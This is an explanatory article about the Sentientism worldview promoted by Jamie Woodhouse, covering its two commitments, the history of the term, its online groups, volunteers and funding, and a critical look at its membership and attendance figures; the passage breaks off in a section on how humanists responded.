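# Sentientism's online community: groups, volunteers and outreach

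## What Sentientism means and how the community began

Sentientism is a worldview about what to believe and whom to care for, which its promoters sum up as "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings". Jamie Woodhouse, a British consultant and campaigner, has promoted it since 2018, first in a magazine article and then through a website, social media groups, a podcast, talks and school visits. Academics, activists, writers and a larger number of interested lay people have joined the groups that grew up around this work.

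The word "sentientism" predates the project. Philosophers have used it since the 1970s, usually in lowercase, to mean only a moral view. Capitalized, "Sentientism" means the broader worldview that Woodhouse promotes. A sentientist is anyone who holds that worldview, whether or not they use the word or belong to any group.

### The two commitments

A sentient being can have experiences, especially of suffering or flourishing. In Sentientism.info's *Frequently Asked Questions About Sentientism*, Woodhouse gives examples from physical pain to hope, fear and love. He considers it a scientific question which beings are sentient. On present evidence, he includes humans and nearly all other animals, but excludes rocks, rivers, plants and some very simple animals such as sea sponges. Plants can behave and signal in complicated ways, but they do not appear to have the kind of information processing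 that sentience needs. Where the evidence is unclear, many sentientists give a creature the benefit of the doubt.

Naturalism, the commitment about belief, means in this community forming beliefs from evidence and reason rather than from faith, revelation or unchallengeable authority. Human senses and reasoning are limited, so a naturalist treats every belief as probable at best and open to revision. Woodhouse's main argument is that people can invent endless claims that no evidence supports, so any choice among them is arbitrary. He adds that many such claims lead to poor decisions and discriminatory ethics.

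Sentientism's moral commitment is sentiocentrism, the view that all sentient beings deserve moral consideration. Woodhouse reasons that we can best judge whether an outcome is good or bad from the perspective of those it affects. Only beings with experiences have a perspective, so all of them should count. At a minimum, people should not needlessly exploit, harm or kill them.

Neither commitment implies the other. A vegan who gives up all animal products because her scripture forbids harm to living creatures, and who accepts that scripture on faith, is sentiocentric. She may behave exactly as a sentientist would, but she is not one, because naturalism rules out faith as a basis for her ethics. A secular humanist, someone with a non-religious outlook based on reason and concern for human beings, meets the naturalist commitment but is not a sentientist if he thinks that a pig's suffering does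 not matter at all.

Woodhouse still welcomes the vegan's compassion. In a 2023 interview with Emma Park, editor of the British magazine *The Freethinker*, he named ahimsa, the Hindu, Buddhist and Jain principle of doing no harm, as one of Sentientism's ancient sources.

Woodhouse's definitions of a sentientist are not quite consistent. On the welcome page of Sentientism.info he describes sentientists as people who hold no supernatural beliefs, and the site's *What is Sentientism?* has similar wording. In the FAQ he emphasises how people form their beliefs, and accepts that some religious people do so in a naturalistic way. Someone who thinks, after weighing the evidence, that a god probably exists would meet the FAQ's definition but not the welcome page's. People who give animals some moral weight but still eat them are a borderline case between humanism and sentientism. Woodhouse told Park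 that a sentientist should be vegan. He acknowledged that some people who use the label disagree, but said he thinks they are mistaken.

### What Sentientism leaves open

Woodhouse calls Sentientism a "platform", meaning it fixes the two commitments and stays neutral on most other philosophical questions. It can be held by utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on well-being, by deontologists, who think in terms of duties and rights, and by people whose ethics centre on virtue or care. It excludes any theory that gives a group of sentient beings no moral consideration, such as nihilism or the kind of relativism that lets a society decide that some sentient beings do not matter.

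Sentientism also leaves open whether all sentient beings count equally. In the FAQ, Woodhouse gives no official answer to whether a sentientist would save a chicken or a human from a burning building. Some sentientists argue for equality because a simpler animal's pain may be just as intense as a human's. The animal may even suffer more, since a human can understand what is happening, take medicine or think about something else. Others give more weight to beings with richer experience or more complex interests. Woodhouse told Park that he thinks killing a cow is not as bad as killing a baby, though both are bad.

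He was less neutral at the start. Posting as Jamie, he announced his first article in *Humanism needs an upgrade... Sentientism?*, a thread on a forum of the Center for Inquiry, an American secularist organisation. There he described Sentientism as granting "degrees of moral consideration" to all sentient beings. The later wording requires only that the consideration be "meaningful", so it also includes people who reject any ranking.

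Because of this openness, the worldview settles few hard cases. When he and Park discussed mosquitoes, venomous snakes and a housing development that would displace wild animals, Woodhouse could say only that harm needs a strong justification and that the answer depends on one's ethical theory. He agreed in *Sentientism*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists (people who use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good), that the worldview is not a comprehensive moral system. He wants it to be a simple baseline that very many people could share.

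Sentientism covers artificial minds only if they are sentient, so intelligence alone would not qualify a machine. Woodhouse (2026), writing for teachers of religious education, counts only humans and other animals as sentient so far, but adds that people may one day create or meet artificial or alien beings that should matter too.

It is less clear how such a mind would have to feel. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers notes that people use "sentience" both for consciousness of any kind and for the narrower capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. He imagines a "philosophical Vulcan" that consciously perceives, thinks and pursues goals but never feels pleasure or pain, and judges that killing one would be roughly as serious as killing a human. Woodhouse defines sentience as the capacity for experience in general but bases his argument for its moral importance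 on suffering and flourishing, so his definition alone does not settle whether the Vulcan matters morally. When a reader on the Center for Inquiry forum raised a similar example, Woodhouse replied that he would give neutral experience some moral worth, though less than suffering or flourishing. He also doubted that an advanced artificial intelligence could work without some sort of positive and negative feeling.

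### The history of the word

The earliest formal use that Woodhouse knows of is in a 1975 paper by Joseph L. Lewis, "Homo Sapienism: Critique of Roe v. Wade and Abortion". By Woodhouse's account, Lewis attacked the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling by arguing that being human is what counts, with or without sentience. Lewis used "intelligent sentientism" to mean extending that status to other intelligent life, such as genetically engineered humans or aliens. He did not consider animals, and his idea has almost nothing in common with Sentientism beyond the word. This attribution rests on Woodhouse's FAQ alone, and general reference accounts of the term begin two years later.

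In "The Liberation of Nature?" (1977), which the philosopher Eric Katz describes as a classic critique, John Rodman used "sentientism" as a criticism. His main target was Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* had appeared in 1975. Rodman complained that Singer had widened the moral circle only far enough to include most animals, while "the rest of nature is left in a state of thinghood", so that forests and rivers would have value only as resources for sentient beings. Woodhouse quotes this passage in the FAQ, and reference works give the same author and year. They also record a second hostile use, which Woodhouse leaves out. In 1980 the theologian Andrew Linzey defined sentientism as an attitude that arbitrarily favours sentient beings over others. Woodhouse largely accepts Rodman's description but rejects the complaint. He told Park that he cares deeply about trees and rivers, but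 only for what they do for beings that can feel.

Richard Ryder adopted the reproach "sentientism" as the name of a view he held himself. Ryder was a British animal advocate who had put the word "speciesism" on a leaflet in 1970. In *Souls and Sentientism* (1991), published in the journal *Between the Species*, he described morality as a concern for all sentients, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. He took the word to a general readership in July 1991 with *Sentient morality*, a letter to *The Spectator*. It called a morality of sentientism "the ethical way forward for the future" and expected it to cover sensitive aliens and sentient machines when they arrived. Chalmers credits Ryder with introducing the term, but Rodman had used it in print fourteen years before the paper Chalmers cites.

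Ryder's own texts only partly support Woodhouse's claim in the FAQ that Singer, Ryder and the novelist Brigid Brophy presented their view from the start as a naturalistic worldview. In the *Spectator* letter, Ryder wanted morality to be rational and looked to science for evidence of which animals can feel; he thought a fly might not pose a moral problem. But when Ryder (1993) defined the term in *Sentientism*, he asked only that "sentiency, in whatever host it arises, should guide our morality", which a devout believer could accept.

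In recent years, Woodhouse proposed widening "Sentientism" to mean applying evidence and reason to every subject, not just to the question of who can suffer. He also wanted it to stay neutral between ethical theories, unlike Singer's utilitarianism or Ryder's later "painism", which gives suffering special weight. He proposed "sentiocentrism" for the older, purely moral meaning. Academics have not adopted this usage. Chalmers and general reference works still use "sentientism" only for a claim about moral status. A philosopher who defends sentientism in a journal is therefore not endorsing Woodhouse's worldview, and may never have heard of it.

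### Woodhouse's route to the project

Woodhouse came to Sentientism from humanism. He told Park that he had spent most of his corporate career as a consultant and now worked mainly on charitable and open data projects, with Sentientism taking up more and more of his time. He had become an atheist in his teens. Humanism attracted him because it combined a naturalistic worldview with compassion for everyone, but its focus on a single species bothered him.

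He became a vegetarian at about 25. Many years later he concluded that the reasoning behind that choice should have made him a vegan, and he changed his diet in about 2017 or 2018, five or six years before the 2023 interview. The change led him to reconsider humanism. He cared about other people because they could suffer and flourish and wanted to live, not because of their species, so he could not see why his concern should stop at humans.

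### The 2018 article and its argument

Woodhouse made the case for Sentientism in "Humanism Needs an Upgrade", published in the online magazine *Areo* in October 2018. The article presented Sentientism as a little-known philosophy that keeps humanism's reliance on evidence and reason but extends its moral concern to animals, and potentially to artificial and alien intelligences. In the summary on Sentientism.info's *Resources* page, he predicts that Sentientism will eventually become humanity's predominant way of thinking, and that adopting it offers the best chance of dealing with problems from climate change to artificial general intelligence. *Free Inquiry*, an American secular humanist magazine, published an article with nearly the same title in April 2019.

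Several fellow humanists told him that humanism was already enough, and he answered them in Sentientism.info's *Is Humanism good enough?*. He acknowledged that Humanists UK and the International Humanist and Ethical Union, the movement's global umbrella body, both mentioned sentient animals in their definitions of humanism, and he did not want to split a movement he supported. But he argued that the name itself encourages anthropocentrism, the habit of giving humans moral priority because they are human. As evidence, he said he could find only one humanist campaign that dealt with animals. It concerned stunning animals before slaughter, and seemed to him motivated as much by opposition to religious privilege as by concern for the animals. He added that most humanists still bought animal products.

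This evidence describes what humanists do and does not show that humanism forbids them to do more. *A New Dimension for Humanism?*, which Woodhouse co-wrote for The Humanist in 2021, argues from humanist premises. Humans evolved to favour family and friends, and humanists use reason to extend their compassion to strangers, so concern for animals can seem like a further extension of that compassion. The firm difference between the two worldviews is that sentientism requires its adherents to give moral weight to animals, while humanism only permits it.

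### The first channels

Woodhouse told the Center for Inquiry forum that he was surprised to find so little public discussion of the idea, and over the next two years he created places to discuss it. The website was running by May 2020, when the animal advocacy site All-Creatures.org reposted *Is Humanism good enough?*. The website's version of the essay ends by inviting readers to write to a Twitter account or join one of the "friendly community groups". The largest of these became a Facebook group open to anyone interested.

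Woodhouse next began publishing videos, and then a podcast. Sentientism.info's *Update on the Sentientism "Movement" (if that's what it is)…* announced the podcast to a mailing list of academics, activists, celebrities and writers whom Woodhouse said he had "spammed". By then he had published six "Sentientist Conversations" on YouTube, with early guests including the writer A. J. Jacobs and the environmental campaigner Zion Lights. He also said the community groups were already growing.

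The update is undated, but on 2 January 2021 the Irish atheist campaigner Michael Nugent (2021) linked to the website, YouTube channel, podcast, Facebook group and Twitter account in *Why I am a Sentientist*. All the main channels were therefore open by then, about two years and three months after the *Areo* article. The podcast had reached its 55th episode by May 2021.

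## How the groups and website are run

Woodhouse has kept adding channels since early 2021. In April 2026, Sentientism's *Groups* page listed 22 places to follow, join or support the project. Volunteers created several of them.

### The Facebook group and the other channels

Woodhouse describes the private Facebook group as the liveliest of these communities. Only members can read its posts, but anyone interested can join, whether or not they are a sentientist. This hides a member's posts from colleagues or relatives outside the group, but not from critics who join. In Sentientism's October 2025 update, Woodhouse said he was reorganising the group's chats so that people could find conversations on particular topics, including education.

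Most of the other channels fall into a few types:

| Main use | Channels | What people do there |
|---|---|---|
| Open posting | Facebook page, Bluesky, Twitter, Mastodon, Instagram, TikTok, Quora, Trust Cafe | Follow the accounts and reply, mostly in public |
| Sharing resources | Reddit | Post links, vote on them and comment |
| Live chat | Discord, WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal | Talk by text, or by voice on Discord |
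| Professional and academic contact | LinkedIn, Academia.edu | Meet others whose careers relate to Sentientism; read Woodhouse's papers |
| Structured debate | Kialo | Develop or challenge a thesis about Sentientism |
| Joint projects | World Community Grid, Missing Maps | Lend spare computing power to research; draw maps from satellite images for humanitarian teams |

The remaining entries are a Goodreads group, the donation site Patreon, and Beyond Animal, which builds digital platforms to promote animal-free products.

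Woodhouse suggests Signal for people who would take a risk by discussing the worldview openly. In his advice to local groups, he mentions social, political and legal risks, and he thinks either half of the worldview could cause them. Someone might need to hide their lack of religious faith or their opposition to using animals. Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a chat can read them. But the *Groups* page has a public invitation to the Signal group, and encryption cannot protect a member from someone else in the same chat.

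The long list of channels doesn't necessarily mean there is much conversation, since Woodhouse has been willing to try very small platforms. When he opened a Sentientism page on WikiTribune Social, a network set up by the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, he called the network a "minnow" in Sentientism's announcement but thought it might suit people who were frustrated with commercial social media. The list's Goodreads entry repeats the description of the private Facebook group word for word, apparently by mistake, so it doesn't tell visitors what the Goodreads group is for.

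### Written norms for discussion

The clearest norm is that people need not agree with Sentientism to take part. Woodhouse repeats this on the website, in his updates and in event invitations, and he asks local organisers to follow it too. A group's member count may therefore include people who are not sentientists.

He has written down few other norms. On the *Groups* page he says there are "no rules" beyond the definition of Sentientism. He regularly asks readers for criticism and questions. When he shared two interviews on Sentientism's Telegram channel in early 2023, he added that he was only one sentientist and that others would disagree with him on something. In the FAQ he writes that people with religious or supernatural beliefs deserve the same compassion as anyone else.

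Woodhouse hopes people will share these attitudes, but they would not help a moderator deal with insults, spam or a member who keeps starting the same argument. Facebook groups, subreddits and Discord servers often post their own rules on such matters. Woodhouse's pages about the groups contain no such rules for Sentientism's groups and do not explain who may remove a post or a person, so they do not show whether moderation is strict, lax or fair.

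### What the website offers

Members of the Facebook group suggested the first questions for the FAQ. In Sentientism's *Help us build our FAQ!*, Woodhouse asked readers for more questions and better answers. The answers are still his own work, and some are in the first person. He thanks Josh Milburn for helping to trace the history of the word "sentientism" and takes responsibility for any errors.

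The resources section of Sentientism.info is mostly podcast conversations, with some news updates. Recent guests include the philosopher Keith Frankish, the theologian David Clough and Elizabeth MeLampy, a lawyer who has written about animal festivals. The section works better as an archive than as an introduction, and newcomers would learn more quickly from the FAQ.

Woodhouse uses the "In Action" pages to consider how society might change if more people accepted the worldview. In the notes to an episode of his podcast, *Sentientism*, he listed education, politics, rights, economics, justice, agriculture and environmentalism among the subjects. On the education page, he says schools should teach pupils to judge evidence in every subject, and should consider other animals in lessons on history, geography or economics as well as ethics. Schools would also teach Sentientism as one worldview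 among others and let pupils choose for themselves. He adds that few institutions yet address both evidence and compassion for all sentient beings, and names the Institute for Humane Education as an exception.

The politics page lists parties and movements that readers might support. In Sentientism's *Sentientist Politics*, which announced the page, Woodhouse described them as having either a naturalistic focus or a focus on animals. He hoped that "maybe one day" there would be parties with both.

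Woodhouse calls the education page a work in progress and invites changes to it and to the rest of the section. The volunteer host of a London meetup in May 2026 offered the pages on culture and language as a starting point for discussion in Sentientism's *Sentientist Afternoon*. The pages contain Woodhouse's suggestions and any contributions from readers, and sentientists have no procedure for adopting them as a common programme.

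Sentientism's *Raising Awareness* lists tasks for readers who want to do something immediately. Woodhouse estimates that most take less than 30 seconds. People can put #Sentientist in their Twitter profile, like or repost something about Sentientism, vote on Reddit links, or turn on notifications for new posts. A few tasks take more effort, such as writing an article, contacting a politician or persuading a well-known philosopher to appear on the podcast.

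Woodhouse describes the list as "tactical awareness raising", and most of the tasks would make the word more visible without directly changing how anyone treats animals. They also make online activity harder to interpret, because a like or a hashtag may come from someone deeply committed to the worldview or from someone who spent ten seconds following a suggestion.

### Local groups and volunteers

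Most of the community is global and online, but Sentientism's *Local Groups* page links to seven groups for particular places. New Zealand, Indonesia, Canada, England and Los Angeles have Facebook groups. Edinburgh has a hub on both Telegram and Facebook, and London has a WhatsApp group. The England and London groups were new in mid-2025, when Woodhouse announced them and Sentientism's first in-person meetup.

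Anyone may start another. Woodhouse offers seven informal suggestions:

1. Choose one platform. Signal is useful where confidentiality matters; otherwise, pick whichever platform local people already use.
2. Invite people, including those who do not share the worldview.
3. Invite Woodhouse, who is willing to be an administrator.
4. Send him an email address so that he can add the organiser to a shared Slack workspace.
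5. Reuse material from the website and other groups, including the logo.
6. Let him add the group to the website's list.
7. Help the members develop the group as they wish. Meeting in person can be a good step, but organisers should take care over privacy and security.

An organiser could run a Sentientism group without following any of this advice. One who followed it closely would have Woodhouse as a fellow administrator, talk to other organisers in a workspace where he controls at least some of the invitations, and rely on his website for publicity. This is a sensible way to help a beginner, but it also keeps him near the centre of a network that he describes as having no governance.

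Volunteers do much of the day-to-day work. In Sentientism's June 2023 update, Woodhouse thanked those who "set up and run" each of the communities. Philip Powell created and runs the Discord server, and Bradley Dorfan helped set up the Quora space. A volunteer named Michael facilitates the England group and organises the London meetups, while Patrick hosts the London WhatsApp group. The Slack workspace lets group facilitators and others working on Sentientism share ideas.

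Other volunteers speak in schools. In October 2025 Woodhouse was looking for people to help him and Sash Joliffe meet a growing number of requests, and by March 2026 he was "slowly building" a network of speakers for visits and remote sessions. Joliffe also gave Woodhouse five minutes of his own speaking time at Vegan Camp Out to introduce Sentientism. Much of the help seems to come through personal favours and offers like this. Woodhouse's pages describe no formal training, terms of office or chain of responsibility for volunteers.

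### "Just a worldview, not an organisation"

Woodhouse writes on the *Groups* page that Sentientism is "just a worldview, not an organisation". Nobody has to register or pay to hold it. People can add their names to the website's wall of sentientists, but he treats this as a public declaration rather than membership.

The description fits less well if "Sentientism" means the project that promotes the worldview. Woodhouse hosts the podcast, writes the updates, trains teachers, speaks in schools and has drafted part of a book. In a 2023 interview with Park, he called the movement "anarchic, informal, unorganised" and the project a "personal mission". Volunteers could probably keep the Discord server or the London chat going without him, but it is much less clear who would continue the podcast or the website, since his updates name nobody who shares responsibility for either.

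Woodhouse also told Park that the movement had no money, and the *Local Groups* page still has similar wording. But in June of the same year he thanked two supporters, Denise and Tarabella, for contributing to production costs through Patreon. He thanked five people by name in October 2025 and the same five in March 2026. Supporters can give through Patreon, the donation site Ko-fi or a paid YouTube membership. He also sells mugs, T-shirts and stickers, and earns "a quid or two" when someone buys a podcast guest's book through his online shop.

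He asks for donations towards technology, content production and promotion. The updates give no totals, so they don't show whether the income covers these costs or whether he pays most of them himself. The project does raise funds, but with five named supporters, "no money" is close to the truth as a description of scale.

In October 2025 Woodhouse said he was considering setting up a UK charity to promote the worldview with "a little more structure and governance", and perhaps some funding and staff. He had drafted a constitution and was thinking about possible trustees, who would be legally responsible for the charity. By March 2026 he had applied. He wrote in Sentientism's *Lunch (or just a drink) in London on 15th March?* that "they already have questions", but did not say what the questions were.

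As of December 2026 there is no known decision on the application, and no known entry for Sentientism on the charity register. The Charity Commission, which registers charities in England and Wales, processed 9,840 applications in the financial year 2024–25, according to its publication *An evolving charity sector* (2025). It approved 53% of the applications it received that year, as the accountancy body ICAEW reports in *The Charity Commission's evolving approach to increasing registrations*. That rate is a poor guide to the result of this application because it covers thousands of very different applicants.

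If the Commission approves the application, the project will have a legal structure, and "no governance" will no longer be accurate. Woodhouse's reasons for applying suggest that he sees some disadvantages in the informal arrangement.

### "Is this a cult?"

In the FAQ on Sentientism.info, Woodhouse answers "Er… no" to the question of whether Sentientism is a cult, and calls it an "anti-cult" if anything. He argues that cults enforce beliefs that nobody may challenge, while sentientists treat their beliefs as provisional. He adds that cults tend to have autocratic organisations, with strict boundaries and penalties for people who disagree or leave, whereas Sentientism is a worldview with nothing to join or leave.

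His other documents mostly support this answer. He invites people who disagree, makes donations optional and tells local organisers to let members shape their own groups. Although he is by far the most prominent figure, he does not claim authority over what other sentientists think. Other people run some of the main discussion spaces, and he never asks anyone in his guidance to obey a leader or avoid outsiders.

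The argument that there is nothing to leave is weaker, because it applies only to the worldview. People join the Facebook group, and its administrators can presumably remove them. Whether the groups tolerate dissent depends on what happens when a member argues with an organiser or criticises the project. A FAQ written by the project's main promoter is not good evidence about that, but moderation records or accounts from people who have left would be.

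Sentientism also can't be entirely provisional. On its Telegram channel in early 2026, Woodhouse warned against adding "specific, hard-coded beliefs" to the worldview, saying they make any worldview dogmatic. But Sentientism's own two commitments are fixed, so new evidence can change a sentientist's mind about whether insects feel pain much more easily than it can change what Sentientism is. Someone who rejects either commitment after careful thought is no longer a sentientist. This isn't a sign of a cult, since every worldview needs some content and the person loses only a label.

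## What the membership, audience and attendance figures show

The Facebook group had almost 2,000 members in early 2023, and the Reddit community reached 2,000 in late 2025. The YouTube channel had 20,000 subscribers by late 2024. Recorded attendance at London meetups has ranged from 8 to 15 people.

Most of these numbers come from Woodhouse, who publishes them in occasional updates or when a channel nears a round number. The record is therefore patchy and would probably omit a channel that was losing followers. But in about March 2024 he told Sentientism's supporters that the channels were "still pretty tiny" for a project that hopes to persuade eight billion people.

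The latest known figures are from May 2026. Dates marked "about" are estimates based on the known dates of articles and events that Woodhouse mentioned around the same time.

| Date | Channel | Count | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, before 2023 | Facebook group | People from 43, then 45, then 56 countries | Woodhouse's forum comments |
| About February 2023 | Facebook group | 1,999 members from 100 countries | Sentientism on Telegram |
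| June 2023 | Podcast | 41,000 downloads | Sentientism's update |
| June 2023 | YouTube | 1,584 subscribers, 65,000 views, 10,000 hours watched | Same update |
| June 2023 | Website | 13,000 visitors and 132,000 page views in a year | Same update |
| June 2023 | Twitter and Instagram | 4,817 and 635 followers | Same update |
| About mid-2023 | YouTube | 2,000 subscribers | Sentientism on Telegram |
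| About March 2024 | YouTube | 14,000 subscribers, 167,000 views | Sentientism's update |
| About March 2024 | Podcast | About 1,200 subscribers, 56,000 listens | Same update |
| About late November 2024 | YouTube | 20,000 subscribers | Sentientism on Telegram |
| November or early December 2025 | Reddit | 2,000 members | Sentientism on Telegram |
| About January 2026 | Spotify | "Heading towards" 1,000 followers | Sentientism on Telegram |

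### Members and countries

With 1,999 Facebook members across 100 countries, the average is about 20 per country. The distribution is probably very uneven, but Woodhouse's post has no breakdown by country. If half the members lived in Britain and the United States, the other 98 countries would average about ten each.

A single person adds a country to the total, so the rise from 43 countries to 100 shows that the idea has spread widely, but not that it has a following in each country. The average of 20 members per country, some of whom may never post, also helps to explain why so few countries have a local group.

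The introduction to the Sentientism *Groups* page mentions people from "around 100 countries", but the entry for the Facebook group gives "around 80". Woodhouse had already claimed 100 countries for the Facebook group alone in early 2023, so he probably updated the introduction and forgot the entry, though the introduction could be counting every group. Even the higher number may be more than three years old.

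### Views, downloads and subscribers

The June 2023 update has the fullest audience figures for any single date. By then, viewers had watched 10,000 hours of video over 65,000 views, an average of about nine minutes per view. Many of the conversations are far longer. For example, two older episodes that Woodhouse reissued as audio in early 2025 each run for about an hour and a half.

Nine minutes is an average, and some people probably left within seconds while others watched to the end. The total of 10,000 hours is enough for at most about 6,700 complete viewings of a 90-minute conversation, or roughly one view in ten. The true number must be lower if anyone watched only part of a video.

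The podcast's 41,000 downloads also cover a large back catalogue. Woodhouse had released episode 148 by about March 2023, so the average was under 280 downloads an episode. A download is weaker evidence than watch time because podcast apps can download episodes that nobody plays. The podcast's hosting service, Spotify for Creators, uses each device's internet address and software details to estimate the audience, according to the Podnews listing for *Sentientism*. Someone who listens on a phone and a laptop may therefore count twice.

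YouTube subscriptions then grew much faster than viewing. Between June 2023 and about March 2024, subscribers increased almost ninefold, while total views increased about two and a half times. The channel had gained one subscriber for roughly every 41 views until June 2023, but gained one for every eight over the following months. The cause can't be determined from these totals. A few popular short clips or a promotion could have produced this pattern, and in either case the new subscribers might vary greatly in how interested they were. The figure of 20,000 subscribers is therefore a poor measure of how many people regularly watch the interviews.

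Podcast listening grew more steadily over the same months, from 41,000 downloads to 56,000 "listens", if Woodhouse meant the same thing by both words. The 2024 count of 1,200 podcast subscribers may include apps other than Spotify, so the nearly 1,000 Spotify followers in early 2026 do not necessarily represent a fall.

The Podnews listing also gives one of the few counts that Woodhouse did not publish himself. In May 2026 it showed 126 ratings across four podcast services, averaging 5.0 out of 5. People who tried an episode and lost interest are less likely to have left a rating than listeners who like the podcast.

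### Why the totals don't add up to a membership

Adding these numbers together doesn't give the size of the community. Woodhouse encourages people to join as many of the groups as they like, so one person may be a Facebook member, a Reddit member, a YouTube subscriber and a Twitter follower. The published counts don't show how many people belong to more than one group. If the Facebook group still had 1,999 members when Reddit reached 2,000, the two groups could have contained anywhere from 2,000 people, if every Facebook member was also on Reddit, to 3,999, if nobody belonged to both.

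Adding up views and downloads makes even less sense, because they count events rather than people. One listener who plays 100 episodes contributes as much to the podcast total as 100 listeners who each play one.

Membership figures also don't show how many people take part. Someone who joined in 2019 and never returned still counts as a member in 2023. The number of people who post or comment in a typical month would be a better measure of activity, but none of the published figures provide it. Members also don't necessarily agree with Sentientism, since the groups are open to people who reject it.

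The counts may also miss sentientists. Woodhouse writes on the *Groups* page that "millions of people" already hold the worldview and that most of them have never heard the word. This is plausible, since there are many non-religious vegans, but the membership figures aren't evidence for or against it. Testing it would require a population survey covering both how each person forms beliefs and which animals they think matter.

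### Meetups

The community held no in-person events of its own for about its first seven years. Sentientism planned the first as a picnic in London's Regent's Park and moved the second indoors for the autumn (Sentientism, 2025). By May 2026 there had been five more meetups, including the first global one online.

| Date | Place | Suggested topic | Recorded as "went" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2025 | Regent's Park, London | None known | Not known |
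| 25 October 2025 | London, indoors | None known | Not known |
| 7 December 2025 | Keepers Kitchen & Bar, London | Education | 13 |
| 25 January 2026 | London | None known | Not known |
| 15 March 2026 | The Spread Eagle, London | Economics | 15 |
| 9 May 2026 | Zoom | Education | 26 |
| 17 May 2026 | The Spread Eagle, London | Culture and language | 8 |

The attendance figures come from Luma, the events site where people signed up. Sentientism's page for the December meetup is labelled "13 Went", and its March and May event pages also use the word "Went". The pages don't make clear whether this counts people who arrived or only those who registered. Actual attendance may have been lower, or higher if someone brought a friend.

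The page for Sentientism's *Sentientist online meet-up* records 26 people but gives no date. It almost certainly describes the event of 9 May, because Woodhouse had announced that as the first online meetup and the same volunteer hosted it. The meetup drew more people than any London meetup with a known count, which is unsurprising since nobody had to travel. Those 26 people equal a little over 1% of the Facebook group's last known membership. Time zones may have kept some members away, and others may never have seen the invitation.

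The fall to eight people on 17 May is hard to interpret. The pub was not taking table bookings that day because of the Hackney half marathon, so the host had planned only informal drinks. The online meetup had taken place eight days earlier. Three London counts are also too few to establish a trend.

The attendance figures also don't show how many different people came. The London figures add up to 36, but if the same regulars attended each time, only 15 people may have been involved. These numbers are small, but they are better evidence of commitment than the online totals, because spending an afternoon discussing economics in a pub takes more effort than subscribing online.

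### The wall of sentientists and the suspected list

The website has two lists, a wall of sentientists and a list of suspected sentientists. Each tile on the wall shows a name and often a picture, a short statement or a biography. People can add themselves through a form on the website's *We are Sentientists* page. The suspected list contains public figures who, in Woodhouse's opinion, probably share the worldview. In June 2023 the wall had 353 names and the suspected list had 224.

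Of the two lists, only the wall records consent. Woodhouse launched the other in Sentientism's *Normalising rationality and compassion*, explaining that it was for people who "haven't (yet) said they agree". A typical candidate might be an ethical vegan who is also an atheist or a humanist. Anyone can nominate a name, and the physicist Max Tegmark was added after somebody nominated him through Sentientism's web form. His listing shows that Woodhouse and a visitor to the site thought he fitted the description, not that he supports Sentientism or has heard of it.

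Woodhouse wanted to make the worldview seem less "weird" by associating it with well-known people. That could work even if the guesses are wrong, which is a good reason not to treat 224 as a count of supporters.

The oldest page of Sentientism's *We are Sentientists* wall has 25 tiles, most with the signer's own words or just a name. One person wrote "my dad told me about it and i thought yep that sounds like me". Another was "not fully sure yet" and wanted to see whether the people matched the words. Only one tile links to an interview with Woodhouse.

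The newest tiles look different. On one version of the first page, 20 of 30 tiles link to an interview with the person on the podcast or YouTube channel. These are mostly third-person biographies that end with a note on the guest's diet, beliefs and moral scope. The guests may have requested or approved these tiles, but the page doesn't show how each was added. Some of the wall's later growth therefore reflects Woodhouse's interviews more than strangers coming forward.

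That growth has also been slow. The wall had 100 names when he launched the suspected list and 353 in June 2023. A later version had about 415 names on 14 pages, with about 30 on each full page. The wall has since reached 15 pages, which would mean between 421 and 450 names.

Adding the wall to the suspected list would count some people twice. The researcher Tobias Baumann, the psychologist Melanie Joy and the management professor Kendra Coulter have tiles on the wall, and Sentientism's *Testimonial Category* also lists them under "Suspected Sentientist". Woodhouse may have moved them to the wall without removing the old label.

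A third list, also titled *We are Sentientists*, covers "nearly" sentientists, people whom visitors nominated but who, in Woodhouse's view, don't meet the definition. The Queen guitarist Brian May is vegan but has said he sometimes believes in some sort of god. The physicist Sean Carroll is an atheist who opposes needless suffering but accepts the painless killing of animals that cannot plan for their future. Woodhouse invites anyone on the list to correct their entry or join the wall.

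The psychologist Steven Pinker is on this third list even though, according to his entry, he is comfortable calling himself a sentientist. Woodhouse's reservation is that Pinker doesn't seem to have applied the view to what he consumes. But the signer who was "not fully sure yet" is on the wall. Woodhouse thus holds the public figures he assesses to a stricter standard than the people who fill in the form, so a name's place on the three lists depends partly on how it was added.

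## How humanists, effective altruists, animal advocates and teachers have responded

### The podcast, articles and book

Woodhouse does much of his outreach through the podcast, which had nearly 250 conversations by March 2026, according to Sentientism's update that month. He asks guests "what's real?" and "who matters?", and then how people could make a better world. Guests usually answer the first question by explaining how they form beliefs, and the second by saying which beings they care about. Listeners can then judge how close each guest comes to Sentientism, and some are far from it. Guests have included the philosopher A. C. Grayling, the journalist Henry Mance and Ingrid Newkirk, president of the animal rights group PETA.

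Some podcast guests come from the community. Sentientism noted on Telegram that the filmmaker Jay Shapiro had long belonged to one of the groups when he appeared in 2023. He had declared himself a sentientist near the end of an earlier recorded conversation, Sentientism's *Dilemma Hangout with Jay Shapiro and Jamie Woodhouse*, and Woodhouse commented that he "probably was at the beginning too". Talks like this may more often give people a name for what they already think than change their minds.

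In the episode notes for *Sentientism*, Woodhouse invites listeners who are sentientists to add their names to the wall, and anyone interested to join the Facebook group. He also reaches new audiences by appearing on other people's shows. On The Animal Turn's episode *Sentientism with Jamie Woodhouse*, the host asked him about tensions that his own guests had pointed out. When he publicised a June 2025 appearance on the podcast Changed My Mind, he himself asked on Sentientism's Telegram channel whether the slogan was "so generic it says nothing".

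Besides his magazine articles on humanism, he has written for Sentient Media, Open Global Rights and Greeneralia. According to Sentientism's October 2025 update, he had drafted the first six chapters of a book, "Everything and Everyone", about 50,000 words in all. By March 2026 some publishers were considering the proposal, though he thought the odds were low.

### Humanists and atheists

The first recorded objections came from people who liked the idea. When Woodhouse, posting as Jamie, shared his 2018 article on the Center for Inquiry forum, a member called Advocatus found it very interesting but didn't think humanism needed an upgrade yet. Advocatus wrote that humanists were already struggling to correct religious people's belief that humanists worship themselves, and that it would be even harder to explain that sentientists don't worship animals.

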